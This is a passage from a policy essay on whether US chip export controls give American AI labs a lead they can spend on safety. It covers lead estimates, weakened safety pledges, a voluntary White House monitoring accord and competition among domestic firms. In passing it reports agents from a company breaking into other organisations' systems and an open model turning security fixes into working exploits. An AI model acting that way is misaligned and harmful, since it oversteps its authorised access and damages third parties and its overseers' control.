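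The estimated gap also varies with the tasks chosen. British testers found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks but nearly seven on long attacks, so an estimate for cybersecurity depends on the mix of the two. Even two general indexes from one company can disagree. Raschka used a long-run index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, on which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on the firm's index for new releases, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and Fable 5.1 scored 53. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than either, with 58.

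All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The estimates therefore omit any time that companies spend testing a finished model before release. If an American company tests its model for two months and a Chinese rival releases its own at once, the estimates understate the American lead by two months.

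### How much of the lead comes from the controls

American developers would probably have some lead even if China could buy every chip it wanted. The controls deserve credit only for the difference:

time bought = lead with controls − lead without controls

No one can observe how large the American lead would be without the controls. Tarun Chhabra, a former White House official, argues in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that if China had chips to match its talent and energy, it would be in a much tighter race with the United States. A vice-president of Tencent's cloud unit similarly predicted in 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap in the short term, according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power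 for the same results.

His figure allows a rough estimate. If effective compute at the frontier grows about twelvefold a year, as estimated earlier, a handicap of two to four times is worth

log 2 / log 12 ≈ 0.28 years, or about 3.3 months

log 4 / log 12 ≈ 0.56 years, or about 6.7 months

This is about as long as the whole lead, so on this estimate Chinese developers would be roughly level with American ones without the controls. The estimate probably overstates the controls' effect. An executive who wants more chips has reason to stress how much the controls hurt, and Brookings attributes the Chinese labs' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as to export controls. A start-up that can't afford 100,000 chips would be short of them even in an open market.

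By Raschka's method, the American lead has shrunk since 2025. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* reports that in January 2025 Amodei described DeepSeek as close to American models that were seven to ten months old. The shrinking lead is disappointing for supporters of the controls, but it doesn't settle the question, because the lead might have shrunk faster without them.

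A lead of any length adds to safety work only if the leader slows down or does more of that work than it otherwise would. Three months in which only American companies have the most capable models may serve the US government's military aims. But if those companies spend that time training the next model at full speed, they will reach the next dangerous ability no later and no better prepared than without the lead.

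### What the leading companies did

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once committed to pausing development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index say all four have since weakened or dropped those commitments, which they called "moving the goalposts" (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). The institute campaigns against racing to build superintelligence, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, but anyone can compare the old and new wording of the companies' published policies.

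OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A long lead ought to make such a clause less necessary, since a rival far behind has no comparable system to release. The companies nevertheless weakened their safety pledges while the chip controls were in force and most Chinese models were several months behind. Either the lead was too short to reassure them or Chinese developers were not the rivals that worried them.

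OpenAI has stopped work several times, though mostly after something had gone wrong. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face attack forced the company to pause model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The company has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved on their systems. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) recounts a late-September New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. A company deliberately using its lead for safety work would have slowed down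 when it received those warnings.

Anthropic has gone further voluntarily. In September it committed to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access so that they could check its training processes as well as its finished models. Two months later Amodei disclosed a delay in training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The delay could support the case for the controls, but how strongly depends on how long it lasted, what Anthropic did with the time, and whether it would have waited if a Chinese rival had been closer behind.

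The best example of the lead being used for safety involves a model's release rather than its training. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking, which one of Z.ai's open models roughly matched by September. Holding it back would have protected hardly anyone if an equally capable model had been free to download in April. The lead gave defenders about five months to find and repair flaws before anyone could use a model that skilled without restrictions.

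Those months are useful only if repairs reach users. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits while the fixes were public but not yet in the version people were using. Withholding Mythos Preview also did not slow work on its successors.

There is less evidence on safety spending. Amodei says Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining the risks, but that phrase is too vague for outsiders to track from year to year. The three leaders' scores on the safety index fell slightly between the winter and summer editions, so the index provides no evidence that they became more careful as models grew more capable.

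Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think their companies are not careful enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that neither company was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees, but Robinson was unusually well placed to see how OpenAI tested its models, and his complaint fits the report of ignored warnings.

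### How much delay a short lead allows

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but the lead is three to seven months. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, American companies could delay by only that long before losing their lead. They could spread the delay out, for example by working at half speed for six months with a three-month lead, but the total delay would be the same.

Slower American progress might also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms and weights to steal. Suppose that for every month American developers delay, Chinese developers lose a fraction a of a month. They then gain only 1 − a months on the leaders for each month of delay, so the Americans can afford

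delay = lead / (1 − a)

With a = 0.5, a three-month lead would allow a six-month delay, and a six-month lead would allow a year. A three-month lead would allow a year only if a were 0.75. Nobody has measured a. Chinese developers use published methods and, allegedly, the outputs of American models, which suggests that a is well above zero, but their own research also contributes to their progress.

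Parrack argues that months are the wrong unit. He puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, and King's projection of what China owns implies an even larger ratio. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. On the same relationship, an American lab that moved half of its research compute to safety work would still be faster than its Chinese counterpart:

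√(3.5 / 2) ≈ 1.3

This is a better argument for chip controls than the lead in months, because the controls restrict compute. Anthropic, in a policy paper on what the world might look like in 2028, likewise attributes the democracies' lead in compute to the export controls and to American and allied innovation. An American lab could keep up such a shift for as long as the compute ratio lasted, whereas it can use up a lead in time only once.

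However, the estimate that American labs do research 1.9 times as fast is hard to reconcile with the recent record. At that speed, their lead should have grown by several months a year, but by Raschka's figures for Chinese models, it has been shrinking. Copying could explain the difference, or the advantage may appear only as AI takes over more of the research, as Parrack expects. He also warns that the lead is worth little if another country can steal model weights or algorithmic secrets, and he doubts that American labs can protect themselves from a determined government without help. Slower development would give them time to improve security, which would protect the lead and reduce the risk of misuse.

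### Objections to racing

Some critics reject the idea that staying ahead can make AI development safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a race to build artificial general intelligence would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and make technical safety research less likely to succeed. They doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely, and they think international cooperation could achieve most of the benefits with much less risk.

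Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, focuses on what governments give up to stay ahead. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that sacrificing lasting safety rules for such a temporary advantage makes no sense. He argues that when each country drops its rules for fear of the other, both become less safe.

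Defenders of the controls can accept much of this. The controls slow a rival without requiring American companies to go faster or Congress to relax any rule, so a government could combine them with strict regulation at home. Even a short lead is better than none, because it gives the developer of a dangerous model some time to respond before others have one too, as the five-month lead did in the case of Mythos Preview.

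That answer is weaker if officials use the lead as a reason to avoid regulation, or if the controls prevent cooperation. In Roussel and colleagues' model, widening the gap can make the country behind less willing to pause. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, but he sees the threat of restrictions as a way to obtain a mutual slowdown. This would work only if Washington were willing to ease the restrictions once Beijing agreed, which would be difficult for a government that regards the lead as an end in itself.

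### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI, with leaders of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

- **Monitoring:** Companies watch their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models do not break into other systems.
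- **Internal checks:** A team inside the company confirms that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- **Outside audit:** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- **Board oversight:** An independent committee of directors receives reports from all of these groups.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The voluntary accord creates no new legal requirements, although it includes a statement that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start", Basu reports.

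If the companies keep their word, the accord could make the most difference at xAI, which had the lowest safety score of the American developers. An outside auditor would be a significant change for xAI, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already do some of what the accord requires.

None of the four layers limits the speed of development or sets a danger level at which a company must stop. A company could pass every audit and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. The accord may make development somewhat safer at a given pace, but it doesn't commit anyone to use the American lead for safety work. Companies could use the regular meetings to agree on a slower pace, if the law allowed competitors to do so.

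### Rivals at home

An American company that slows down has to worry about whichever rival is closest, at home or abroad:

usable lead = the smaller of (lead over American rivals, lead over Chinese rivals)

Chip controls can lengthen American companies' lead over Chinese rivals, but not their leads over each other. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 all scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index for new releases. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored five points higher, but no company could count on staying months ahead of its American competitors. If OpenAI had stopped for three months, its customers could have moved to Anthropic or Google the same day, even if the American lead over China's Moonshot had been twice as large.

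Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames this commercial race, in which companies compete for market share and investors' money, and objects to letting them regulate themselves. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI was under similar pressure. On the day of the accord, it launched several more independent AI products and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. However, Altman also said he would delay taking OpenAI public until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

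Many people in the industry say they want to slow down, but not alone. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed Amodei's September proposal within a day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier. This resembles the situation Fudenberg and Koh modelled, in which rivals would all do better at a slower pace but each races because it expects the others to.

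A company gives up little by publicly supporting a slowdown until it has to delay a product, but the plan includes steps that would be costly if governments enforced them. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and he acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), they include compulsory risk assessments, outside audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development.

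The US government can hold AI companies back. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, Parekh reports. Holding back one company mostly helps its American rivals, but 20 days is much shorter than the American lead over China by most estimates. The government could limit all American developers for a few months without Chinese developers taking the lead.

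Competition among American companies therefore keeps them from using most of their lead for safety work, even without pressure from China. Under a common American limit, each company could slow down without losing customers to the others, and the size of the lead over China would determine how long the limit could last. Chip controls would then give companies more time for safety work. Without such a limit, the controls mainly protect a lead that no company can use on its own, apart from occasional decisions to hold back a model like Mythos Preview.
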